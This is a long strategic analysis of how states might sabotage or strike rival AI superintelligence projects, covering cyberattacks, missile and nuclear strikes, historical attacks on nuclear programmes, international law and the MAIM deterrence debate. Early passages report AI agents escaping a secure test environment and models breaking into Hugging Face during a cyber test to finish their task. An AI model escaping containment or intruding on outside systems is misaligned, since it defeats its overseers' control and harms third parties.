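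Companies still have to fix the software flaws their models find. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that OpenAI's agents got out of a secure test environment in September, after the company had already strengthened it. That environment was meant to contain models, so its failure is only indirect evidence about security against spies. An AI that is good at finding software flaws would also provide limited protection against a trusted employee working for a foreign government.

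If the leader's defences improved quickly, a rival might attack sooner. Suppose that nuclear retaliation rules out a missile strike, and that a cyberattack currently has a 30% chance of preventing a loss of 100 but itself causes the rival a loss of 2. The rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the project is close to decisive success. Attacking now is worth 4 (20% of 30, less 2). If the rival could wait until it knew whether the project was close, and attack only if it was, waiting would be worth 5.6 (20% of 28), so it should wait. But if it expects the leader's AI to have made a cyberattack impossible by then, waiting is worth nothing, and it should attack now even though it thinks the project is probably not close to decisive success.

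If better network security blocks a cyberattack, a rival that hasn't ruled out force might use it instead. The missile strike described earlier is the better choice only when b is above 0.65 if this more effective cyberattack is available, but that threshold falls to 0.30 if it isn't. A government that put b at 0.5 would therefore switch from hacking the project to bombing it. Better network security could then make a leader less safe, if its data centres were still easy to hit and its threats of retaliation weren't enough to deter a strike.

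### Mistaking spies and accidents for saboteurs

An intruder who can read a project's test results may also be able to alter them. The victim usually can't tell whether the intruder means to spy or to sabotage, and the Volt Typhoon intrusions show that access can be alarming even before anyone uses it to do damage. A rival might break in only to find out whether the project is a threat, and the leader might respond as if sabotage had begun.

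Accidents can also look like attacks. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its models had reached the internet during a cyber test and broken into Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. According to CSIS, they did it to complete their assigned task. If the website had belonged to a Chinese laboratory, Beijing would have seen a skilled intrusion by American software. Washington could have truthfully denied ordering it, but the denial alone would not have shown Beijing that it was an accident, because a government that had ordered the intrusion would also have denied it.

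A project can also mistake an ordinary failure for sabotage. Suppose that 10% of unsabotaged training runs fail badly and that 80% of sabotaged runs do. A company that thought there was a 5% chance of sabotage before a failure should put it at about 30% afterwards. If it had started at 20%, it should put it at about 67%. A government that was already suspicious because tensions were high could therefore conclude from an ordinary failure that it was under attack.

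Even publishing research on old sabotage can arouse suspicion. In *A “Psychological Warfare” to Show Off Cyber Capabilities*, the Chinese security company Antiy praised SentinelOne's technical work on Fast16 but concluded that the timing and motives of its publication served American "psychological warfare" in the Middle East. As AI makes intrusion cheaper, more criminals and smaller states will also be able to carry out attacks that once suggested a major power was responsible. One of them could damage an American or Chinese project and lead the two governments to blame each other.

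## Missile and nuclear strikes on AI projects

A missile strike leaves much less doubt than a cyberattack, because the victim knows it has been attacked and the attacker can inspect the damage on satellite images. Hendrycks and colleagues rank strikes on data centres and their power plants as more severe than any form of hacking, and think such strikes would probably be unnecessary. A government might still turn to missiles if its hackers failed.

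### What an attacker could destroy

The obvious target is the data centre where the model is training. Most of its value is in the chips, but they can't run without electricity and cooling, so an attacker could hit a substation or the cooling plant instead. That would probably stop training for less time than destroying the chips, because the owner could bring in generators and chillers, though large transformers can take years to replace.

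Copies of a finished model would probably survive a missile strike, as they would a cyberattack, so a strike would mainly destroy computing capacity. Suppose a country has a million AI chips and expects that number to double over the next year. If new chips arrive on schedule, the country would be back to a million in about seven months after losing half its chips, or in a year after losing all of them. Recovery could take longer if the country also had to rebuild the data centres and power connections needed to run the new chips.

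To get a longer delay, an attacker would have to stop the project from replacing what it lost. Katzke and Futerman name chip factories as likely targets alongside data centres. But most advanced AI chips are made in Taiwan, so attacking the factories there would turn a dispute over an American project into a war over Taiwan. Such an attack would also leave the chips already in use untouched, so a project that was close to success could still finish.

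An attacker could also target the researchers. According to Inkstick's *The Long History of Assassinating Nuclear Scientists*, at least four countries have captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists from nine national nuclear programmes. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* ranks frequent assassinations of leading AI researchers just below missile strikes in severity, and deniable sabotage, such as paying local criminals to cut a data centre's fibre-optic cables, one step lower. Killing researchers would be a poor way to stop AI development, because several competing companies employ people who understand the methods. A project that had automated most of its research would also depend less on human researchers.

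### The attacks on Amazon's data centres

Data centres have already been attacked in a war. After the United States and Israel attacked Iran in February 2026, Iran fired missiles and drones at Gulf states that host American forces. In early March, drones struck two data centres in the United Arab Emirates owned by Amazon Web Services, a cloud computing provider. Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reported that another drone damaged a third site, in Bahrain, when it landed nearby. Fortune's *Iran’s revenge drones damage data centers for Amazon Web Services* (2026) quotes the company as saying that the strikes damaged buildings and disrupted power, and that firefighting caused water damage.

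The outages affected banking and payments (Kahn, 2026, *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*). Cloud companies guard against such failures by spreading services over several sites. This protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once (Christian, 2026, *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*).

Tom's Hardware's *Amazon’s Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks* reported that repairs to Amazon's data centers would take several months. Cruise missiles later hit the Bahrain site, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. In September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon's cloud service in Bahrain was still effectively offline, and the company gave no date for restoring full service. Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran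 Strikes*, reports that Amazon had given up on recovering data stored only in one of its three UAE zones. Most customers had by then resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still reach.

An AI laboratory that kept copies of its weights abroad would be in the same position as those customers. It would have more trouble moving a large training run, because few places have thousands of idle AI chips. Repairs might go faster in peacetime, when the owner wouldn't have to worry about further strikes.

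Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military, so these were not preventive strikes on AI. The attacks confirm that private ownership may not protect a data centre. They are a poor guide to how the United States would respond in peacetime, since it was already at war with Iran.

### Whether a data centre can be protected

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre at more than five times the speed of sound. Iran damaged Amazon's buildings in the Gulf with much slower and cheaper weapons. Those attacks suggest that an attacker may not need hypersonic missiles, though they don't test whether a data centre could be defended from them.

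The owner could put the data centre underground. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that this would take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise total spending to several hundred billion dollars. If an ordinary data centre took 18 months, a buried one would take four and a half to seven and a half years. Hendrycks and colleagues give no breakdown of the costs, so the estimates are best read as rough. Cooling a very large supercomputer underground would be difficult, and expanding it tenfold later would be close to impossible. A rival could also sabotage the site during construction.

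The UAE had planned a 5-gigawatt AI campus covering 10 square miles of Abu Dhabi, in partnership with American companies. After Iranian attacks, the project will probably become a network of data centres across the country, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026). Officials are considering air defences, blast-resistant concrete and some underground construction, and may put the most sensitive data inside mountains. Reuters could not establish how this would affect the cost or the schedule.

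The first phase, a $30 billion cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to stay where it is, with some extra protection. Its location became public in April, when Iran's armed forces released a video that named the cluster as a potential target and showed it on a map.

The UAE's preference for dispersal over burying everything fits Hendrycks and colleagues' view that burial is very expensive. But dispersal protects some activities much better than others. Suppose a project occupies ten sites and an attacker has a 90% chance of destroying each one, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one site survives is 65%, and one site might be enough to keep using a finished model. If training the next model takes three sites, the chance that enough of them survive is only 7%, lower than the 10% chance that one large site would have had. Dispersal helps training only if the attacker can't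 find all the sites or doesn't have enough missiles to hit them all.

An underground data centre still has weak points. It needs entrances and power lines, and it has to release its heat at the surface.

### What strikes on nuclear programmes achieved

No state is known to have carried out a preventive missile strike on an AI project, so the best evidence comes from attacks on nuclear programmes. *Attacking the Atom* (Kreps and Fuhrmann, 2011) examines 16 attacks on nuclear facilities between 1942 and 2007. Peacetime strikes delayed the target's programme only modestly. Wartime strikes were less effective because the attackers often missed important sites or didn't know their locations.

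The finding about peacetime is based on very few cases. *Military Strikes against Iran's Nuclear Facilities* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2012) counts only two peacetime strikes since 1941, both by Israel. A broader count in Lawfare, which includes covert operations, lists 70 attacks on nuclear programmes since 1942. Assassination was the most common method, followed by air strikes.

#### Iraq, 1981

In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a research reactor near Baghdad. France had supplied it for peaceful purposes and international inspectors monitored it, but Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, believed that Saddam Hussein would use it to make several bombs. Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* reports that the raid killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian. Iraq was busy fighting Iran and did not retaliate at the time. Ten years later, during the Gulf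 War, it fired missiles at Israel's Dimona reactor and missed.

After Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, France refused to help Iraq's nuclear programme, and Iraq had to take a slower technical route. But *Revisiting Osirak*, a history based on new Iraqi sources, concludes that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme before the raid and started a secret one in response. A decade later, Iraq was close to being able to make nuclear weapons. A government that had left AI development to private companies might likewise respond to a strike by taking over the work and hiding it.

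#### Syria, 2007

Israel asked President George W. Bush to bomb a reactor that Syria was building at al Kibar with North Korean help. American intelligence agencies were confident that the building was a reactor but much less sure that Syria had a weapons programme. Bush expected the mission to be easy, but he refused because he thought bombing a sovereign country without warning or an announced justification would cause "severe blowback". Israel destroyed the reactor on its own in September 2007.

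Syria bulldozed the remains and is not known to have rebuilt the reactor. It didn't retaliate, perhaps partly because Israel did not publicly admit to the raid for more than ten years, which let the Syrian government avoid humiliation. The owner of a large commercial data centre couldn't keep a strike quiet, because its customers would notice.

#### Iran, 2025 and 2026

Fuhrmann and Kreps warned in 2012 that Iran would be a harder target than Iraq or Syria because it had spread its nuclear programme over several sites, might have secret ones, and had the expertise to rebuild quickly. In June 2025 Israel bombed Iran for 12 days. The United States joined in, attacking three nuclear sites, including Fordow, a uranium enrichment plant deep inside a mountain. Three months earlier, American intelligence agencies had said that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, though it had a large stock of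 highly enriched uranium.

An early American assessment put the delay to Iran's nuclear program at a few months, while the Pentagon later said it was closer to two years. Inspectors could no longer verify where the enriched uranium was, and Iran suspended cooperation with them. Iran had fired hundreds of missiles at Israel, but it responded to the United States only by attacking an American base in Qatar, after giving advance warning.

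Eight months later, the United States and Israel still considered Iran dangerous enough to start a larger war. Iran then attacked targets across the Gulf, including Amazon's data centres. A planner who had used Iran's 2025 response to predict the retaliation for another attack would have greatly underestimated it. Any estimate of how much the 2026 war has delayed Iran's nuclear programme is still provisional.

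#### Attacks on China that didn't happen

President Kennedy feared a Chinese bomb and seriously considered using force to prevent one. Fuhrmann reports that the options included sending Taiwanese saboteurs and using tactical nuclear weapons against China's nuclear facilities. The United States raised the idea of an attack with the Soviet Union in 1963, but the Soviets weren't interested. The following year, a State Department study concluded that a Chinese bomb would not change the balance of power enough to justify the risks of an attack. China tested its first bomb in October 1964, and the United States came to accept it.

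In 1969, after border clashes with China, the Soviet Union considered attacking Chinese nuclear facilities, and one of its diplomats asked an American official how Washington would react. China's leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing, put their forces on alert and agree to talks. The Soviet Union never attacked. This is probably the closest precedent for a strike by China or the United States on the other's AI project, because a major power considered attacking a neighbour that already had some nuclear weapons, before that neighbour grew stronger.

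#### Which countries get attacked

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (Fuhrmann and Kreps, 2009) compares strikes on nuclear programs that states carried out or seriously considered between 1941 and 2000. States were more likely to attack if they thought the other country might use nuclear weapons or behave aggressively in other ways. Fear of retaliation or international condemnation did not seem to deter them. Fuhrmann and Kreps add in a 2012 article that states typically attack a country's nuclear facilities only if they have fought that country before.

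The statistical result provides little evidence about whether the threat of nuclear retaliation would deter an attack, because the study covers only targets without nuclear weapons, most of which could do the attacker only limited harm. The result seems to suggest that frightened governments accept heavy costs, which would be alarming for AI, but Fuhrmann also notes that the United States decided against bombing China in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994 partly because it expected the military costs to be too high.

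All the countries without nuclear weapons that suffered such strikes were authoritarian. If that pattern held, an American strike on a Chinese AI project would be more likely than the reverse, and the two countries fought each other in Korea. But the pattern comes from few cases, and a government that expected an American AI to end its nuclear deterrent might not care that the United States was a democracy.

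Strikes on reactors are also an imperfect comparison for strikes on data centres. Israel could delay the Iraqi and Syrian nuclear programmes by destroying one reactor in each country, because neither country had another like it. A leading AI company may have several data centres, and its country may have several such companies. Destroying one company's largest site might only put a competitor from the same country in the lead.

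### Why anyone discusses nuclear weapons

A desperate attacker might be drawn to nuclear weapons because they could destroy an underground data centre that ordinary bombs couldn't reach, and because a few of them could damage electronics across a continent. Katzke and Futerman mention that Russian military planners have suggested limited nuclear strikes, and that China's nuclear build-up has cast some doubt on its promise never to use nuclear weapons first. Delaney puts tactical nuclear strikes and high-altitude explosions at the extreme end of China's options, and thinks that each step up in severity is much less likely than the one before.

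A nuclear explosion in space releases gamma rays that knock electrons loose in the upper atmosphere. These electrons produce an electromagnetic pulse that can reach everything in the explosion's line of sight. For an explosion 400 kilometres up, that extends about 2,200 kilometres from the point on the ground below it. If the explosion were over the central United States, the pulse would cover most of the country and parts of Canada and Mexico. The heat and blast wouldn't reach the ground, so an attacker might think it could ruin the country's AI industry without killing many people directly.

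Delaney writes that a small number of such explosions is thought to be enough to set American AI development back by years. It is hard to know whether that is right. In 1962 the United States exploded a nuclear bomb 400 kilometres above the Pacific. The explosion put out some streetlights in Hawaii, more than 1,400 kilometres away, and damaged several satellites. Modern chips are more delicate than the equipment of 1962, but metal shielding and surge protection can help them survive. The result could range from power cuts lasting days to the loss of many data centres, and the attacker couldn't test the effect beforehand.

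The pulse would also hit hospitals and water systems, so many people might die later even if the explosion killed nobody at once. It would not destroy missile submarines at sea. American commanders would have good reason to suspect that the attacker was trying to blind them before a larger nuclear attack, and they might respond as if one were coming.

A nuclear attack on a bunker would be no easier to keep limited. To reach a deep site, the bomb would have to explode at or just below the surface, which would throw up radioactive soil. Even then, the model's weights might survive in another building.

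Retaliation makes both uses unattractive even to an attacker that expects them to work. On the earlier scale, the feared loss from a successful foreign project was 100. Suppose the attacker is certain that the project is close to success, and that a nuclear weapon would raise the chance of stopping it from 50% to 90%. Using the weapon would then reduce the attacker's expected loss by another 40. If nuclear retaliation would mean a loss of 500, raising the chance of retaliation by eight percentage points would cancel that benefit. Using a nuclear weapon against a nuclear power would surely raise it by more.

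Bennett lists twelve cases in which leaders used nuclear weapons, seriously considered using them, or might have considered it. Leaders used them only in 1945, against Japan, which had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

### How a conventional strike could become nuclear

A nuclear war over AI would be more likely to start with a conventional attack than with a deliberate nuclear strike. Suppose, purely for illustration, that there is a 0.1% chance of a deliberate nuclear strike on an AI project and a 5% chance of a conventional one. If one in twenty conventional strikes led to nuclear war, the chance of nuclear war by that route would be 0.25%, two and a half times the chance of a deliberate nuclear strike.

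Escalation could begin before the first missile landed. The Chinese missiles known to be able to reach the American mainland are built to carry nuclear warheads. American officers who saw one coming would have less than half an hour to decide what it carried and where it was going, and they couldn't assume the target was a data centre. China could avoid this danger by launching drones from near the target. In June 2025 Ukraine attacked air bases deep inside Russia with small drones it had smuggled in by lorry.

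The victim might also see the attack as larger than the attacker intended. Delaney points out that AI infrastructure is closely tied to a country's economic and military power. A strike meant to stop one training run might also shut down computers that the armed forces were using. The victim could retaliate by destroying the attacker's data centres, and the attacker would then have to accept the loss or strike again. If the attacker believed that losing the AI race meant losing its independence, it might strike again.

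Katzke and Futerman also see a danger in believing that a conventional attack would stay conventional. A government that expected any strike to lead to nuclear war wouldn't attack, but it is more likely to do so if it thinks the conflict would stay limited, and it could be wrong about that.

### The law on preventive strikes

The United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other, with few exceptions. The most important is Article 51, which preserves the right of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many lawyers accept that a state may act shortly before an attack arrives. The traditional test for such action comes from a dispute over the *Caroline*, a ship that British forces destroyed in American waters in 1837. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that the need to act must be "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for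 deliberation".

Training an AI model falls far short of the *Caroline* test, which allows a state to strike first only if an attack is imminent. The company training the model isn't attacking anyone, and its government may have no plan to use the model for an attack. A rival state could ask the UN Security Council to authorise force, but the United States and China can each veto this. It could also argue that the test is out of date, because waiting until an attack by a superintelligence was imminent would mean waiting until resistance was hopeless. Accepting that argument would allow any state to attack a neighbour whose technology it feared.

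Strikes on nuclear programmes faced the same problem. Kreps and Fuhrmann found that the strikes that successfully delayed these programmes came well before any nuclear threat was imminent, when international law gives an attacker the least support. The Security Council unanimously condemned the Osirak raid, but few leaders criticised the attack on Syria's reactor, so an attacker might hope that governments would quietly welcome a strike even if they couldn't defend it legally.

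That hope would be weaker if the target were a civilian company. Its data centre might run services for banks and hospitals in many countries, and most of the dead would probably be its employees. Military contracts could make the building a lawful target once a war had begun, but they wouldn't give another state the right to start one. A missile strike on the company would be an armed attack under Article 51, so the host country could lawfully respond with proportionate force and ask its allies to help.

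## Deterrence by threat of sabotage

A state can also threaten an attack to discourage a rival from trying to build superintelligence at all. This is the idea behind mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in March 2025. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang founded the AI data company Scale AI.

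Proponents of deterrence by sabotage argue that other powers would fear a state's AI project because the state could use it to dominate them or could lose control of it. Either fear gives them a reason to sabotage the project. A government that understands this would expect its bid for AI dominance to fail, and so wouldn't make one.

### A prediction and a recommendation

Mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) is partly a prediction that states already face the threat of sabotage, because the largest AI projects need huge data centres that rivals can find and damage. It is also a recommendation that governments keep these projects vulnerable, even if new technology would let them shrink, hide or move underground. Wildeford and Delaney complained in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that the original paper blurred the prediction with the recommendation. A reader defending MAIM in the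 comments agreed that the paper could have been clearer.

A government could accept the prediction and reject the recommendation, for instance by protecting its data centres from sabotage so that it could race. Delaney thinks the recommendation depends on how bad a nuclear war would be, how likely researchers are to make superintelligence safe if they get more time, and how much worse a future dominated by one country would be than a shared one. Someone who thinks superintelligence is almost impossible to make safe without a long pause might accept a few missile strikes to get that pause.

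The threatened attacks form an escalation ladder that starts with covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, missile strikes on data centres and finally attacks on targets unrelated to AI. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), points out that starting with milder attacks gives the other side a chance to back down and lets the attacker see whether those attacks are enough.

Hendrycks and colleagues think the threat could keep the peace, but only if governments look after it. They propose that states:

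- explain their escalation ladders in advance, so that a victim doesn't mistake a limited attack for the start of a war
- build data centres far from cities, so that a strike would kill fewer people
- learn to tell dangerous projects from data centres that only serve customers
- let rivals check what their data centres are doing, perhaps by having an AI inspect the code and report only whether it complies.

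### How it differs from nuclear deterrence

The name MAIM imitates mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side launches a nuclear attack because the other would retaliate. Under MAD, a government can wait until missiles are on their way before it carries out its threat, but under MAIM it has to act before its rival builds a superintelligence, which might make retaliation impossible. This report calls the threatened attack preventive, though MAIM's defenders often call it pre-emptive.

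*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) expresses the difference in a formula. A nuclear first strike becomes worthwhile only if winning is worth more than

V = (I + (1 − π)D) / π

where π is the chance of destroying the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate, D is the damage from retaliation, and I is the up-front cost. If D is 1,000 and I is 10, the threshold is 1,020 when the attacker has an even chance of success, and 9,100 when it has a one-in-ten chance. Secure weapons therefore make waiting safe for both sides. In the model's AI race, the loser has no second strike and can expect to be dominated if it waits, or ruined along with everyone else if the winner loses control. This assumes that superintelligence would bring decisive advantage. If the loser's submarines survived, it would still have a second strike and much less reason to attack early.

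Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, says that MAIM inverts the logic of the Cold War. MAIM requires both sides to be capable of a successful first strike, whereas peace during the Cold War depended on neither side having that capability.

Wildeford and Delaney list seven features that made MAD work. They think MAIM lacks four of them: a clear red line (an act that will trigger a response), visible attacks, a known attacker, and a shared understanding of the rules. They are unsure whether it has the other three: means of retaliation that survive, retaliation that succeeds, and weapons that stay under control. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that this is the wrong standard for MAIM, because MAIM doesn't depend on retaliation and a state may fear sabotage without knowing who would be responsible.

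Anonymous sabotage could discourage an AI project, much as burglary discourages people from keeping cash at home. But a government can avoid an attack by changing its plans only if it knows whose demands to meet.

### Unclear red lines

Abecassis lists conditions for successful deterrence. The first three concern the red line: the other side must be unable to do what the threat is meant to prevent without crossing it, the threatening state must be able to monitor it, and both must know where it is. Hendrycks has suggested drawing the line at thousands of AIs doing AI research without human help.

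Abecassis thinks this is about as late as a state could react. If such a system reached superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival might not detect it in time. A state could also approach the line through small steps, none of which seemed to justify an attack. It might do so without aiming at automated research, because a model trained to be better at programming will usually be better at AI research too. Developers can then improve a model further after training, in ways they don't fully foresee.

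Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections put the time from automated research to superintelligence at months to years. If the time is shorter, inspections could help states enforce an earlier line. They also argue that deterrence doesn't need a precise line. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear force, and no rival has tested how destructive it would have to be. States could clarify their limits in regular talks, and if those failed, a small act of sabotage would show that a project had gone too far.

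The cyberattack comparison is only partly convincing. Nobody knows how large a cyberattack would have to be to bring a nuclear response, but everyone would notice if the power went out. With AI, the two governments may disagree about whether anything has happened. A company could hand nearly all its research to AI but avoid full automation by keeping a few people to approve decisions. Its government might sincerely believe the project was below the line while a foreign government believed it was well over.

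Abecassis would move the line much earlier, to making advanced chips or gathering large numbers of them in data centres. Rivals can count factories and large buildings, but both countries crossed any such line long ago and would have to give up some of the benefits of AI to get back behind it.

### Sabotage that only causes delay

Wildeford and Delaney note that nobody knows whether sabotage would work, and the evidence from cyberattacks and missile strikes suggests that it mostly causes delays. Abecassis reports that in two tabletop exercises about superintelligence, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other covertly, and both projects continued more slowly. Abecassis hadn't seen an exercise in which attacks stopped AI development. These exercises are weak evidence, because the people who write the rules largely decide how well sabotage works.

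A threat to make a project fail is called deterrence by denial, and a threat to cause harm beyond the project is called deterrence by punishment. Suppose a superintelligence project costs a government 10 and is worth 100 if it succeeds. If sabotage stops it 80% of the time, the government still gains 10 on average (20% of 100, less 10), so it goes ahead. Denial alone deters it only if sabotage works more than 90% of the time. At 80%, the attacker also has to threaten punishment with an expected loss of just over 10. Abecassis worries about such threats because attacks on targets outside the project are more likely to lead to war.

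Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) made a related objection in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*. A state that gives in to the threat loses its project, which is roughly what it would lose in an attack, so it may as well continue and hope that the attack fails.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined state. The state would have to spend money on protecting its project instead of on research. If attackers targeted only fully automated research, the state might choose a less risky method. And a state that ignored repeated warnings and minor sabotage would reveal hostile intentions. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that any government would continue despite all this.

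These benefits are real, but they fall short of deterrence. A project that malfunctions for three months and then succeeds hasn't been deterred, unless the governments use those months to reach an agreement. The last benefit could also lead to war, if a government continues its project because it thinks the project is harmless and a rival treats that persistence as proof of hostility.

### Escalation between nuclear powers

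Rehman and colleagues also doubted that either country could credibly threaten such attacks. According to Mazarr's summary of their argument, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja have a smaller task in mind, disrupting the few projects closest to superintelligence. A handful of strikes might do that for a while, but stopping other companies from continuing the work would take many more.

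The victim of sabotage can also threaten to retaliate. Wildeford and Delaney cite the 2018 American Nuclear Posture Review, which said that the United States might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China's leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and so not attack. American leaders who expected China to hold back would have no reason to slow down.

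Rehman and colleagues feared that if both sides took the threats seriously, the result would be a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side studying the other's projects almost to the point of paranoia. Arnold points out that fear of sabotage could also prompt the leader to strike first, and that a rival who knew this would have a reason to move sooner.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics really object to the race to superintelligence, which would create these dangers with or without MAIM. A state with little AI of its own, such as Russia, might start a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing its rivals' work. An agreed escalation ladder with many low steps would give such a state options short of war. They also argue that seeking total dominance is itself aggressive, that sabotage can be self-defence, and that governments will come to see it this way as they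 understand the stakes.

The first part of the reply is good, since governments can fear a rival's AI project without having adopted a theory of deterrence. But governments that planned for MAIM would also prepare attacks, place agents in each other's laboratories and state publicly when they would attack, which could make an attack easier to order. Changing norms might help an attacker justify the attack, but the victim would still decide how to respond.

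Orderly escalation may also be harder than it looks. A state can make a threat more believable by showing its missiles, but if it showed how it had broken into a laboratory's network, the laboratory would remove the intruders. Rendall and colleagues warn that a state might enter a confrontation without knowing that cyberattacks had already compromised its systems. It would then underestimate the threat and might refuse a demand it would otherwise have accepted.

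### Whether restraint is stable

Even if both governments preferred mutual restraint to a race, either might do better by racing while the other held back, in which case restraint would not be an equilibrium. Restraint under MAD comes close to an equilibrium because a country that attacks can expect to be destroyed, whereas a country that races under MAIM may lose only its AI project.

A larger prize makes restraint harder to maintain. In the example above, where a project costs 10, sabotage has to work more than 90% of the time if success is worth 100, and more than 99% of the time if success is worth 1,000. If a government regarded the prize as infinite, no finite punishment could deter it as long as it had any chance of success. But governments don't seem to think like this. They often reject gambles with a high average payoff because they fear the likely loss, and Abecassis accepts that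 this caution might make MAIM work better than these calculations suggest.

If sabotage is easy, a government that half suspects its rival of cheating may attack even when the rival is keeping to their agreement. Punishing racing doesn't prevent such attacks, so there would also have to be a penalty for unjustified sabotage. But that penalty could also deter a government from sabotaging a project that really was dangerous.

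Hendrycks and Khoja hope that MAIM would hold for some years, until states could replace it with an arrangement they could verify. They see the threat of sabotage as a way to get there, because states would find it hard to accept a voluntary halt without some means of stopping a cheat. MAIM has a lower standard to meet if it only has to be temporary, but much then depends on whether verification becomes possible before one side thinks it can win.

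### Delaney's estimate

In December 2025 Delaney quantified the prediction, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival. The estimate has three steps, each conditional on the ones before.

The first is that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if only the United States has superintelligence. Delaney gives a 70% probability that China will expect this. China watches American AI closely and would probably have months to notice an intelligence explosion, but many influential people there doubt that today's language models will lead to superintelligence. The size of the lead also matters. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) points out that an AI might let a country dominate a rival that is many levels behind but not one that is only slightly behind.

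Delaney gives a 60% chance to the second step, that China then attacks and delays American AI by at least six months. China would have little reason to trust American promises, but it would fear retaliation and might hope to catch up by stealing the technology instead. Delaney also gives a 60% chance to the third step, that the United States then backs down rather than risk a world war. Delaney thinks the American public cares more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating the world, and that China might offer to slow down as well. But American leaders might not want to look weak, or might think China was bluffing.

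Multiplying these gives 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6, or about 25%. The table shows how this result changes with the inputs. It also shows the chance that China attacks but the United States doesn't back down.

| China expects to lose power / attacks / US backs down | China attacks, US backs down | China attacks, US doesn't back down |
|---|---|---|
| 70% / 60% / 60% (Delaney) | 25% | 17% |
| 35% / 60% / 60% | 13% | 8% |
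| 70% / 30% / 60% | 13% | 8% |
| 70% / 60% / 30% | 13% | 29% |
| 80% / 80% / 80% | 51% | 13% |
| 40% / 40% / 40% | 6% | 10% |

Halving any one input halves the main result, but the effect on the risk of war depends on which input changes. Halving either the chance that China expects disaster or the chance that it attacks lowers the chance of an attack that the United States resists to 8%, while halving the chance that the United States backs down raises it to 29%.

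Delaney describes the 25% as the chance that this process will slow AI by at least six months. But the second step already includes a six-month delay, so on Delaney's figures the chance of such a delay is 42% (0.7 × 0.6), whether or not the United States then backs down. The estimate also misses the cases in which MAIM works best. If American leaders never raced because they were sure China would attack if they did, China wouldn't need to attack, and the second step would count as false.

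Delaney treats the three steps as largely independent. The multiplication is correct even if they aren't, as long as the second figure is the chance that China attacks if it expects to lose its power, and the third is the chance that the United States backs down after such an attack. But it is easy to forget these conditions when estimating each figure separately. Suppose the United States is equally likely to have a cautious government, which would back down 90% of the time, or a stubborn one, which would do so 30% of the time. The average is 60%. If China can tell them apart, it might attack 90% of the time under the cautious government and 30% of the time under the stubborn one, which also averages 60%. The United States would then back down after 75% of attacks, and the final result would be about 32% instead of 25%.

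The connection matters even more when a government tries to change one of the numbers. Delaney notes that China is less likely to attack if it expects a strong response. Suppose the United States commits itself to retaliate, which lowers its chance of backing down from 60% to 30%. If China's chance of attacking stayed at 60%, the chance of an attack that the United States resists would rise to 29%, as in the table. The commitment makes such a clash less likely than before only if it cuts China's chance of attacking below about 34%.

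The figures are one researcher's judgement and have no track record. They are mainly useful for showing where people disagree. For example, someone who accepted everything else but saw only a 10% chance that Chinese leaders would expect to lose their power would get a final figure below 4%.

### Reasons to hide and harden

Hendrycks and Khoja want rival projects to stay "visible and vulnerable to each other". But a government that takes the threat of sabotage seriously has reason to hide and protect its project. Wildeford and Delaney describe how the United States might do this by strengthening its data centres, promising massive retaliation, and making it hard for China to judge how far the work has got or where to strike. Arnold also expects the threat to increase secrecy and counter-espionage, which would make progress even harder to observe.

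Delaney shows that MAIM conflicts directly with pursuing an American lead. Someone who favours MAIM might put data centres in remote places and deliberately keep network security below the highest level, so that rivals could observe the projects and use cyberattacks instead of missiles. Someone who favours an American lead would do nearly the opposite. Weaker security would also help thieves, including criminals and terrorists. Hendrycks has suggested protecting projects well enough to keep out such groups without trying to keep out a superpower, but the same network flaw may let in both.

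If projects became well protected against covert sabotage, MAIM would depend on the threat of missile strikes, which carry a greater risk of war. To prevent that, a state might threaten to attack any large underground data centre while it was still under construction, before it contained any AI. The reader who defended MAIM in the comments thought a single country could enforce such a rule.

Hendrycks and colleagues hope that states will use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out the threat. A state could avoid this problem by threatening to attack any rival that refused inspectors, since a refusal is easy to observe. But it might then have to attack a rival that was hiding only trade secrets.

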